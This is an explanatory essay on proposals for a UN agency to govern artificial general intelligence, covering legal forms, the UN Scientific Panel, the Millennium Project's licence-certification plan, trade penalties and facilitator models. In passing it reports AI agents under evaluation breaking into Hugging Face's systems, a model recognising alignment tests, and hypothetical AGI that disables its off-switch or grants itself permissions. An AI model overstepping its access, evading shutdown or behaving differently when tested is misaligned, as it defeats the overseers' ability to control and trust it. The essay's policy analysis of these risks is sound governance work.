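# Proposals for a United Nations agency to govern artificial general intelligence

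## What a UN specialised agency is and what the UN already does on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. No international organisation has authority over its development, though many people have proposed that one should. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, covers 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI, some specifically for AGI. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, want states to use the UN General Assembly to request a draft treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, wants a UN AGI Agency.

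These proposals differ most over what powers the body would have, and over whom. It might only advise governments, or it might check the work of national regulators, or it might hold power over the laboratories themselves, with inspectors who can enter a data centre and officials who can stop a training run. Whom it can reach depends partly on law, because a treaty binds the states that join it and not the companies inside them. An international body therefore ordinarily reaches an American or Chinese developer only through American or Chinese law. One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which states created under the UN's law of the sea convention. It signs exploration contracts directly with mining companies that a member state sponsors. States could write something similar into an AGI treaty.

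### What the legal form settles

People use "UN agency" loosely, for at least four kinds of body.

| Form | Founding act | Members | Money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | Decision of the Secretary-General, within a budget from the General Assembly | None of its own | UN budget and donations | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| General Assembly programme | Assembly resolution | None of its own | Mostly donations | UN Environment Programme |
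| Specialised agency | Its own treaty, then an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter | States that join the treaty | Its own budget | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Related organisation | Its own treaty, then an agreement with the UN outside Article 63 | States that join the treaty | Its own budget | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

A UN office or programme is quicker to create than a specialised agency, because no state has to ratify anything, but it is also weaker. The General Assembly can run the UN's own affairs, but it can generally only recommend what states should do, and it cannot give a programme powers over states that it lacks itself.

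Governments create a specialised agency outside the UN, by agreement among themselves. Article 57 of the UN Charter then provides for a link to the UN if the agency has wide responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, the UN body for those fields, negotiates the terms of the link and the General Assembly approves them. The Council may then consult the agency and make recommendations to it, but cannot give it orders.

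The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also has its own treaty, members and budget, but it is not a specialised agency. It is a related organisation and reports to the General Assembly and, on matters of peace and security, to the Security Council. The distinction matters because a significant part of the literature reviewed in *International AI Institutions* refers to an "IAEA for AI", which, taken strictly, means a related organisation that can report to the Security Council. Calling for a "specialised agency" instead assumes, without argument, that AGI belongs with health and aviation rather than with nuclear material.

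An agency created by treaty has its own members, which need not match the UN's. Liechtenstein, for example, belongs to the UN but not to the World Health Organization, and the Cook Islands belong to the World Health Organization but not to the UN. The agency also has its own budget, usually funded by donations and members' dues. It normally has an assembly of all members, a smaller council or board that meets more often, and a secretariat under a director.

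Specialised agencies differ in their powers. The council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, adopts safety standards, and a state that departs from one must notify the organisation. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The International Monetary Fund, also a specialised agency, attaches conditions to its loans and weights votes by each member's financial stake. A government can therefore infer from a proposal for "a UN specialised agency for AGI" roughly how it would pay and vote, but not whether anyone could inspect a laboratory in its territory.

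### What would count as AGI

The drafters of a treaty would also have to decide which systems it covers. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, divides AGI into three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, with each version helping to build a better one. Glenn expects it in two to five years. Later AGI is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

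The agency's work would depend on which stage of AGI its mandate covered. Glenn notes that, by the first definition, some people think AGI already exists. If they are right, an agency with a mandate over early AGI would have to license or exempt products already on sale. A mandate over mid AGI would cover far fewer systems, probably inside a handful of companies, and the agency would monitor research more than products. An agency whose authority began only at the third stage would be useless, because by definition nobody could control the systems it was supposed to regulate.

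The middle definition looks the most workable for a regulator, but its boundary is unclear. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, noted in July that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. People are still involved in that feedback loop, so someone would have to decide how much human review keeps a system out of the category. Glenn also relays a narrower test from the head of Microsoft AI, under which a system should be shut down if it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all four without human involvement.

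According to Glenn's summary, the expert panel that reported to the Council of Presidents warned that AGI could bring an irreversible loss of human oversight, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, and extreme concentration of wealth and power. The panel wanted certification to cover alignment with human values, controlled and non-deceptive behaviour, and secure development. An agency that covered all of this would deal with arms control and economic distribution as well as technical safety, which is a far larger job than testing models for self-improvement. The panel went no further than asking for a feasibility study of a UN AGI agency.

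Other proposals avoid the term AGI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) refers instead to "advanced AI systems", which it defines as highly capable and general purpose, and leaves the threshold to whoever sets the standards. The campaign group PauseAI would require approval for training runs above a certain size. Unlike definitions based on ability, a size limit can be applied by a regulator before the system exists, but size is only a proxy for what the finished model can do.

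### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution carried out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states had adopted in 2024.

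According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join it. The Secretary-General put forward 40 people, no more than two of any one nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. In March they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report. It may also publish shorter thematic briefs, form working groups, and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

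The Dialogue, the political half, brings all member states together with companies, academics and civil society to compare national approaches and look for common ground. According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its second meeting, in New York in May 2027, will consider the Panel's next annual report.

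Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has regulatory power. The United Nations states that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". Both are also limited to non-military matters, so the Panel's July report left out military AI and autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Some of what worried the Council of Presidents' experts therefore falls outside the mandates of both bodies.

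At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international organisation to analyse new models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa said that the prescribing would happen in Geneva, where states take part in the Dialogue. States may reach agreements there, but nobody has to comply with them.

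The July report describes a gap that an agency might fill. The Panel found that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves and no outside body verifies them. Most countries also lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. On institutions, the Panel went only as far as calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists.

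Governments tried to limit the UN bureaucracy's role even in this modest arrangement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they meant to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support, and were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The head of that office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the specialised agency for telecoms. The Panel also has little funding. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and one private foundation for contributions without which it could not have done its work. An inspectorate would have more trouble running on donations than a body that writes reports.

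### Whether the Panel deals with AGI

Glenn's slides from May 2026 quote Bengio as saying, "There is unfortunately no AGI working group in the UN AI Panel." One group looked at misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and at related security and safety issues. Bengio said most members worried much more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Some of them, including academics and people with industry ties, resisted anything they found hypothetical. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. His remarks are second-hand, and Glenn was campaigning for such a working group, but they are detailed and Bengio was in a position to know.

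The prediction was wrong. The July report treats loss of control as the first risk of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and finds current oversight inadequate to manage it. In July the Panel had also named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely topics for thematic briefs. The first brief, on 21 September, instead covered a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the United Nations' press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory.

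There is still no sign of a working group on AGI. AGI is not one of the seven domains in the July report, and the September release announces no AGI group. But the Panel now studies, under other names, the danger that most AGI proposals are based on.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary liability. If they are right, the remedy lies mostly in national courts, and the breach is poor evidence for a new international agency. Their charge seems somewhat overstated, since the Panel did say the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The real disagreement is over the Panel's further claim that the training methods are the graver concern.

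Although the Panel has stayed silent on policy, Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, at the Security Council two days after the brief came out (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Resolution 79/325 gives neither UN body the power to issue a licence.

### From advice to authority

The proposals cannot be told apart by legal form, so researchers have sorted them by function. Ho, Bengio and colleagues list eight functions, including supporting safety research, building consensus on risks, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these into four model institutions: a commission of experts, a governance organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. The Scientific Panel is close to the commission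 of experts, but the UN has no counterpart to the other three.

*International AI Institutions* uses seven models. The Panel fits the one for scientific consensus and the Dialogue the one for political consensus. Bodies that certify countries' regulation come under policy coordination. Under enforcement the review places, among others, a "global watchdog agency" with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful AGI projects. Both schemes also cover research and the sharing of benefits, which a body could take on whatever its powers. For the dispute over a UN agency for AGI, a shorter scale of three roles is enough:

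- A facilitator informs, advises, convenes and trains, and cannot bind states or companies.
- A certifier checks whether a state's own licensing system for AGI meets an international standard, and leaves the licensing of developers to that state.
- A central authority itself permits, forbids or carries out AGI development, and can inspect and penalise.

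## The agency as certifier of national licences

The Millennium Project developed the most detailed plan for a UN certifier in a three-phase study. In the first phase, researchers asked 55 experts from the United States, China, Russia, Canada, Britain and the EU 22 questions about AGI. They turned the answers into 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance, which a much wider group rated in the second phase. The project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the ratings and describes a UN AGI Agency that would certify how each country licenses non-military AGI.

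The study defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, about as well as people or better. This is narrower than defining AGI as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, because the system must also be able to change itself.

### One system, from safety case to revocation

Suppose a Canadian company builds Heron, an AGI that runs supply chains and can rewrite its own code. Before anyone uses it, the company must convince auditors that it is safe. The company would submit what engineers in other industries call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would have to show that Heron cannot disable its off switch and that it shuts down automatically if it breaks a guardrail. Built-in software would also have to pause Heron and trigger an evaluation whenever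 Heron did something its designers had not anticipated. The auditors would check the training material for bias and review the company's security and staff vetting.

The Canadian regulator then decides whether to grant a licence. The regulator would set criteria for when Heron may act without first asking a person. Canada would also need a law on who is liable if Heron causes harm.

The UN agency checks the national regulator, but the Millennium Project is inconsistent about how. In some places the agency certifies "national licensing procedures", and in others "a national license". If it certifies procedures, it might examine Canada's every few years, and it needs staff who understand regulators. If it certifies each licence, it needs staff who can assess Heron themselves and review the Canadian regulator's decision, and no licence takes effect until the agency agrees. That would make it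 close to a central authority. Certifying procedures is more workable and fits the rest of the design better.

Once Heron is in use, audit software inside it sends data continuously to the regulator, which has its own link to the UN agency. Heron's customers keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators can reconstruct a decision. Authorised third parties test without notice whether Heron still meets its licence terms. The UN agency may also inspect Heron's code at random to review its ethics, while protecting the company's intellectual property.

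If the inspectors found that an update had let Heron grant itself new permissions, Canada would presumably suspend the licence, and revoke it if the company did not fix the fault. The Millennium Project implies this step but does not describe it. One survey participant described it by pointing to medicines, where regulators keep monitoring a product after approval and can withdraw its licence. For "serious repeat offenders", the plan also has governments and the agency cut off chip deliveries and electricity.

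Participants scored most of these features from 1 to 10. The table gives the share who scored each one 9 or 10.

| Feature | Share scoring it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| AGI cannot disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| People can turn the AGI off, and it turns off automatically, when it violates operating rules | 70% |
| Developer proves safety before UN certification | 57% |
| Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
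| Unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties | 47% |
| UN certification of licensing procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
| Random access to code for the UN agency | 40% |
| National licensing procedures, as a "trust label" | 39% |
| Power to intercept chips or electricity | 38% |
| UN governance software inside every AGI | 33% |
| Real-time auditing through software inside the AGI | 29% |

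Three quarters of participants gave top marks to an off-switch that the AGI cannot disable, but fewer than half did so for national licensing or its certification, which are the core of the plan. A lower score did not necessarily mean opposition. One participant liked the idea of UN software in every AGI but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Participants also could not reject the agency through these questions, which asked only what a UN AGI Agency should include.

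### Why certify regulators rather than companies

The case for this division of labour is that states can already enforce rules against companies. Canada, for example, has courts, inspectors and the power to fine or close a company on its territory. An international agency has none of these and would take years to get them, if states ever agreed. By certifying national regulators, the agency can rely on their powers. This also avoids the problem that a treaty ordinarily binds states, not companies.

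National licensing alone would not be enough, because people outside Canada could use Heron online and thieves could copy it. Competition would also tempt some countries to offer developers an easier licence. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) expect country-by-country regulation to be inadequate in some places and fragmented in others. A common minimum standard, with checks that each regulator applies it, addresses both problems.

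Certification would also help the majority of countries, which lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. Their governments could rely on a licence from a regulator that outsiders have examined. Otherwise, they have to trust what the Canadian regulator or the company says about Heron, or block it. The company would benefit too if one licence gave it access to many markets.

Trade secrets are another reason to keep inspection national. A government with a leading AI company will worry that international inspectors might pass the company's methods to a rival state. In the design by Trager and colleagues, domestic regulators deal with the companies and the international body deals with the regulators, so fewer foreigners see the code. The Millennium Project gives up some of this advantage by letting its agency read code at random. One of its participants suggested a better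 arrangement, in which national regulators have access to the code and report to the UN agency.

### Trade as the penalty

The Millennium Project explains what might happen to a company that keeps breaking the rules, but not what a state would lose if the agency refused to certify it. Suppose Canada's regulator licenses Heron without a proper audit because the company is a national champion. The agency could withdraw Canada's certificate, but Canada could ignore the decision.

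To address this, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects", for compliance with minimum standards on civilian AI. They focus on frontier models capable enough to endanger public safety, whether or not they count as AGI. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In Heron's case, Canada would lose foreign customers for its AI and for goods made with it, and might lose access to the chips it needs to build a successor.

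The model comes from existing international bodies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits states but cannot punish them, though other countries can detain a non-compliant state's ships or keep them out of port. Civil aviation works in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also evaluates whether authorities apply their written rules. An AI certifier would need to check this too, since Canada, for example, could have an excellent licensing law but a regulator that approves every application.

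Trade sanctions usually suffer from a collective action problem, because each state would rather keep trading and let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law in order to be certified. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. States would therefore need to coordinate to stop enforcing the rules, rather than to start. The paper also cites a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended economic and social effects.

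I doubt the arrangement would work equally well against every state.

A small country could hardly do without access to the American, European and Chinese markets. If the uncertified country were the United States or China, its trading partners would have to give up many of the best AI systems, and the certifier would come under great pressure to ignore violations. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods Heron had helped to design. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that digital products can be hard to tell apart but note that techniques exist for marking them. And a company that used Heron only for its own research might export nothing for other states to block, leaving chip controls as the main threat.

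Even so, a trade penalty would strengthen the UN AGI Agency. The best version of the certifier would combine the Millennium Project's licence conditions with the trade rules of Trager and colleagues, and drop the UN software inside every AGI. As one survey participant objected, that software would do little against developers who ignored the law. Anyone who broke into its update system might also gain access to every licensed AGI at once.

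### How much the survey can support

The Millennium Project's second phase was a Real-Time Delphi. A traditional Delphi survey runs in rounds, with each questionnaire built on the answers to the last. In the real-time version, participants can return as often as they like, read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. This one ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. (It puts the number who did not answer at 113, but the difference is 109.)

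Participants also rated how effective five models of global governance would be. Each published percentage is the sum of two rounded figures, so some are slightly too high. The table gives percentages recalculated from the printed counts.

| Model | "High" or "very high" | Recalculated | Published | "Low" or "very low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of many stakeholders, working with narrow AI systems that carry out governance tasks | 90 of 179 | 50.3% | 51% | 19.6% |
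| UN AGI Agency, with some functions at other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 85 of 184 | 46.2% | 47% | 24.5% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 of 187 | 44.9% | 45% | 24.6% |
| Most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 | 41.7% | 42% | 35.6% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 of 190 | 41.1% | 41% | 25.8% |

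These figures are not enough to rank the models. The first two counts differ by only five people. Even in a random sample of 180, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, and the whole table spans only nine points. The order also depends on the measure, since the supervised chip centres come fourth by favourable ratings but last by unfavourable ones.

The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own national branches and contacts, and those interested in the subject chose to take part, so the sample was not random either. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. Europe supplied 39% of participants and Africa 3%, or at most ten people. A larger panel recruited in the same way would have the same bias. Participants could also read each other's comments before rating, so their answers were not independent.

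Also, none of the survey's five models is simply national licensing with UN certification. Fewer than half of the raters thought the closest model, the UN AGI Agency that shares its work with other bodies, would be highly effective. The survey's list of design features and the participants' objections are more useful than its ratings, and several of the objections are more convincing than the scheme they criticise.

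The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a web page on the whole study, makes the exercise sound larger by saying that 335 people assessed the rules and models. That is close to the number who signed in, but only 229 answered. Glenn (2025), a book with the same title that presents the first two phases, says the raters came from 47 countries rather than 65, perhaps because it counts only those who answered. Mindplex Magazine's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* treated the first model's narrow lead as a finding about which model was most likely to work. The third phase consists of five scenarios running to 2035, ranging from failure to success. They were still in peer review when the Millennium Project described them on its page.

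### From the survey to the General Assembly

In June, the Millennium Project (2024) followed the survey with a briefing sheet for governments. It wanted the General Assembly to form a group of willing states to draft a UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. Mindplex Magazine reported on a letter to the Assembly's President that made the same request and added that the convention could lead to a specialised agency for all forms of AI.

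The Council of Presidents gave the idea a hearing. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, it called for a panel of AGI experts to advise the General Assembly. Glenn chaired the nine-member panel, which included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Chinese AI governance expert Lan Xue, and José Jaime Villalobos, who co-wrote the trade-based proposal. In April 2025 the Council welcomed an interim report and asked the panel to finish it, according to the declaration attached to Galbavy's *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025). The panel had submitted the final version to the President of the General Assembly by the time it was published on 28 May, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

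The panel wanted a special session of the Assembly to consider four things:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give states early warning of security risks
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention, with tiers of risk and "red lines" on development
- a feasibility study, ideally a fast one, on a UN agency for AGI

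This is quite different from the agency in the survey. The panel recommended certification for the security, development and use of AGI, but did not say who would certify or whether national licences would come first. It listed licensing under the convention, as one possible response to risk, and the agency as a separate item. It mentioned the IAEA as a suggested model for the agency, but the IAEA is an inspectorate, not a certifier of regulators. The panel therefore backed several parts of the Millennium Project's design, but not the design as a whole.

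Some versions of the report also contain an editing mistake in the certification proposal. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) published extracts the day after the report's release. Under the proposal's heading, they have only a general sentence about governance copied from elsewhere in the report. The Dutch translation, *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie* (The Millennium Project, 2025), has the same sentence. The Portuguese translation, *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (The Millennium Project, 2025), has the intended text.

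Some press coverage gave the report more authority than it had. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented it as a warning from the United Nations. The Council can make recommendations to governments but does not represent them.

Since then the campaign has produced meetings but no agency. In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) described talks with the Council in New York that September and a dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new President, where AGI came up. He was also arranging briefings for member states. In his late 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn urged people to write to their governments for a special session that would lead to an international AGI agency, and to their parliaments for national licensing systems, all within three years. That November he repeated the panel's four requests in the Club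 of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

By May 2026 the special session and the feasibility study were still only items for discussion in the slides that Glenn prepared for the Council. He now proposed a committee of willing states for the study. He also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, draft a model law for licensing AGI. The model law may be his most useful suggestion, because the agency would have little to certify until countries had AGI licensing systems.

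### Whether a developer can prove safety

The plan requires Heron's developer to prove that Heron is safe and aligned with recognised values, but nobody knows how to do that. Several participants in the survey made this point. One found "safety" too vague to audit, another could not see what would count as proof of alignment, and a third called provable AGI a fantasy. The Council's panel wrote, in a passage quoted by dw2, that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence.

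Testing does not fully solve the problem, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. The panel cited a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often recognised when researchers were evaluating its alignment. Heron might likewise pass every test in Canada because it recognised them as tests. The certificate could then do harm by leading governments abroad to take fewer precautions.

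Taken literally, the requirement for proof would stop anyone from licensing an AGI. Some supporters would accept that. Russell, in a statement printed at the front of the survey report, says that creating AGI before solving the problem of governing it would be a fatal mistake that no entity has the right to make. The plan would then amount to a moratorium, and its supporters should argue for it as one. States that would join a licensing scheme might well refuse to join a ban.

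A more modest standard would let the agency start work. One participant suggested defining red lines for plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring formal proof that a system complies. Even that is ambitious, but regulators could at least test for such behaviour and refuse a licence when they found it. Drug regulators require trials, limit a medicine's use and monitor it after approval, without demanding proof that it can never do harm. A certifier could likewise check whether Canada's regulator has competent staff, tests the off-switch, investigates incidents and has ever refused a licence. The agency would have to make clear to everyone who relied on its certificate that it was a judgement about the regulator, not a guarantee of Heron's safety.

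Medicines regulators can usually withdraw a bad drug, but an AGI that had escaped human control might be impossible to recall. For the most dangerous systems, the agency's standard would therefore have to go beyond good procedure and list some capabilities that no regulator may license until safety research improves.

### The military exemption

The UN AGI Agency would certify licences only for non-military systems. One survey participant asked how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI among armed forces, and another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research. In the same survey, 66% of participants gave a 9 or 10 to the agency's ability to deter dangerous AGI arms races, but an agency without authority over military systems could do little about the part of such a race that most worries governments.

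Trager and colleagues defend a civilian scope on practical grounds. They expect the serious risks to arise first in private companies, which do most frontier development. They also argue that military arms control would be slower and harder to negotiate, and that states could use the civilian regime to test methods for it. This is a good argument for starting with civilian AI, provided that companies stay in the lead and governments cannot easily move a project out of the regime.

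The second condition is the weaker one. Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian unless it is built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. If Canada's defence ministry took over the development of Heron's successor, the new system would fall outside the scheme, even with the same engineers and much of the same code, and the government would not have to explain why.

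National laws already contain exemptions of this kind. The EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes similar exclusions across the jurisdictions it studies. The rules that do apply to military AI are often unpublished, so a UN certifier, like other outsiders now, would be unable to tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

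A treaty might narrow the gap by exempting only systems with exclusively military uses. Heron would then still need a licence when the army bought it, because companies use it too, but a version built solely for the army would remain exempt. One survey participant proposed a parallel military programme through the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto it.

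## The agency as facilitator

In the last question of its survey, the Millennium Project asked participants which model of global governance they thought would work for AGI. One anonymous participant answered that a UN agency should be "a facilitator and supporter rather than a central authority", stepping in only where citizens, civil society and states cannot regulate themselves. The Millennium Project also printed more than 30 other answers, and some of those participants wanted nearly the opposite. One wanted a structure like the one that limits nuclear weapons, but with tougher sanctions and every country included.

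A few others preferred a weak agency, mostly because they doubted that the UN could manage a strong one. Two unsigned comments, perhaps by the same person, called for a "declarative" agency that depends on the goodwill of countries, and one explicitly ruled out enforcement powers. Another participant thought the UN was unlikely to enforce rules in sovereign countries and suggested persuasion instead of coercion. Someone with such doubts might welcome a stronger agency if states gave it the means, but the participant who wanted a facilitator on principle would still object as long as states were coping on their own.

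### Chesterman and Hall's agency

None of these participants explained in much detail what such an agency would do. The fullest current proposal is for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposed it on the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just proposed a US-led forum without mentioning the UN. Simon Chesterman is a law professor in Singapore and Wendy Hall is a British computer scientist, and both were involved in an earlier UN advisory body on AI. They write about frontier AI rather than AGI, so their agency would also deal with systems well short of AGI.

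It would have five functions, which are easiest to follow with Heron, the imaginary Canadian AGI.

**Evidence.** The agency would maintain a global evidence base, including evidence on what systems like Heron can do and how they fail. A permanent staff could update it between the UN Scientific Panel's annual reports, but Chesterman and Hall do not explain how the agency and the Panel would divide the work.

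**Testing standards.** Regulators can compare test results from Canada and South Korea only if laboratories in both countries test in the same way. A network of national AI institutes is already developing shared methods, and the International Telecommunication Union adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. A common standard could specify how to test whether Heron deceives people, but Canada would still have to decide how much deception to allow.

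**Incident reporting.** Chesterman and Hall want common standards for reports, but these would not require anyone to report. If Heron gave itself new permissions, the company would know what to write and where to send it, but could stay silent unless Canadian law required a report. Governments may also stay silent. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that no state was likely to be open about an AI it could not control, particularly if others might never trace the system back to it.

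**Capacity building.** The agency could train regulators and lend evaluators to countries that cannot assess a system like Heron. Chesterman and Hall expect that many states would otherwise import rules and tools designed without them. Capacity building may be the agency's most useful function because it needs little cooperation from the leading laboratories.

A company that found a dangerous flaw in Heron could warn other developers and governments through the agency. It would do so only if it trusted the agency to keep the details from rivals and hackers, so the agency would often have to choose between protecting a source and warning everyone.

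Chesterman and Hall say their agency would not be a world government for AI or license every model. Their wording does not rule out licensing a few, but they do not propose it. Canada alone would decide whether Heron could be sold.

### Starting with a coalition

Chesterman and Hall want committed states to begin the work with scientific institutions, civil society and responsible companies, without waiting for a universal treaty. They suggest states such as Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not let either delay the start.

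The Global Dialogue gives some support to this approach. Its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September after months of consultations and two days in Geneva, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Center argues that including everyone makes a universal process legitimate but also makes agreement harder. Protecting children stood out among the summary's recurring themes. That is a worthwhile aim, but an agency that waited for equally broad agreement might take years to address AGI.

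However, a coalition would not be a specialised agency until it had a treaty and an agreement with the UN. Until then, other countries could reasonably ask why they should follow its standards.

China has already founded its own club. On 16 July 2026, ten days after Chesterman and Hall's article appeared, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Magliveras (2026), a law professor who analysed the agreement, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It will build capacity, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, and help members share good practice. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

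WAICO also shows how small such a body can be at first, as it needs only three ratifications to come into existence. Its Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. Magliveras warns that, in an organisation of three, one vote could carry a decision. That would require the only other member present to abstain, but his broader point stands, since a low threshold gets an organisation started without giving it much authority.

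Two coalitions could also produce two sets of standards, and Heron's developer would prefer the easier one. In 2021 Chesterman criticised the Global Partnership on AI, whose secretariat is at the OECD, because its design seemed to reflect a desire to exclude China. He thought it risked splitting the world's approach to AI. His new coalition could cause the same split unless it stays open to WAICO's members and works with WAICO on testing from the start.

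### Who would decide what

Two participants in the Millennium Project's survey outlined governing bodies for an international agency. Both wanted a governing board, a technical advisory council and an industry advisory council, and one also wanted an independent assessment board of AI evaluators from around the world. Neither was describing a facilitator specifically, but the four bodies would suit one if each had clear limits.

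The **governing board** could set the agency's budget and work programme, appoint its director, admit members and adopt voluntary standards, but it could not give orders to Canada or to Heron's developer. A small board would probably work best. Chesterman credits part of the IAEA's effectiveness to its Board of Governors, a group of member states that meets five times a year, while the full membership meets annually.

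The second participant also wanted non-governmental members on the board. An advisory body is a safer place for them, because developers with votes on the governing board could obstruct work that embarrassed them. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal researcher Jianyun Huang proposes a council on which affected communities, developers and states have an equal voice. He adapts the idea from the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments. Chesterman and Hall want companies to take part in the discussions but not control them.

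The **technical council** would decide how to test for a given danger and how to interpret the evidence. It should be able to publish its findings without the board's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to give credible advice. The board could therefore choose many of the questions the council studies, but should have no say in its findings.

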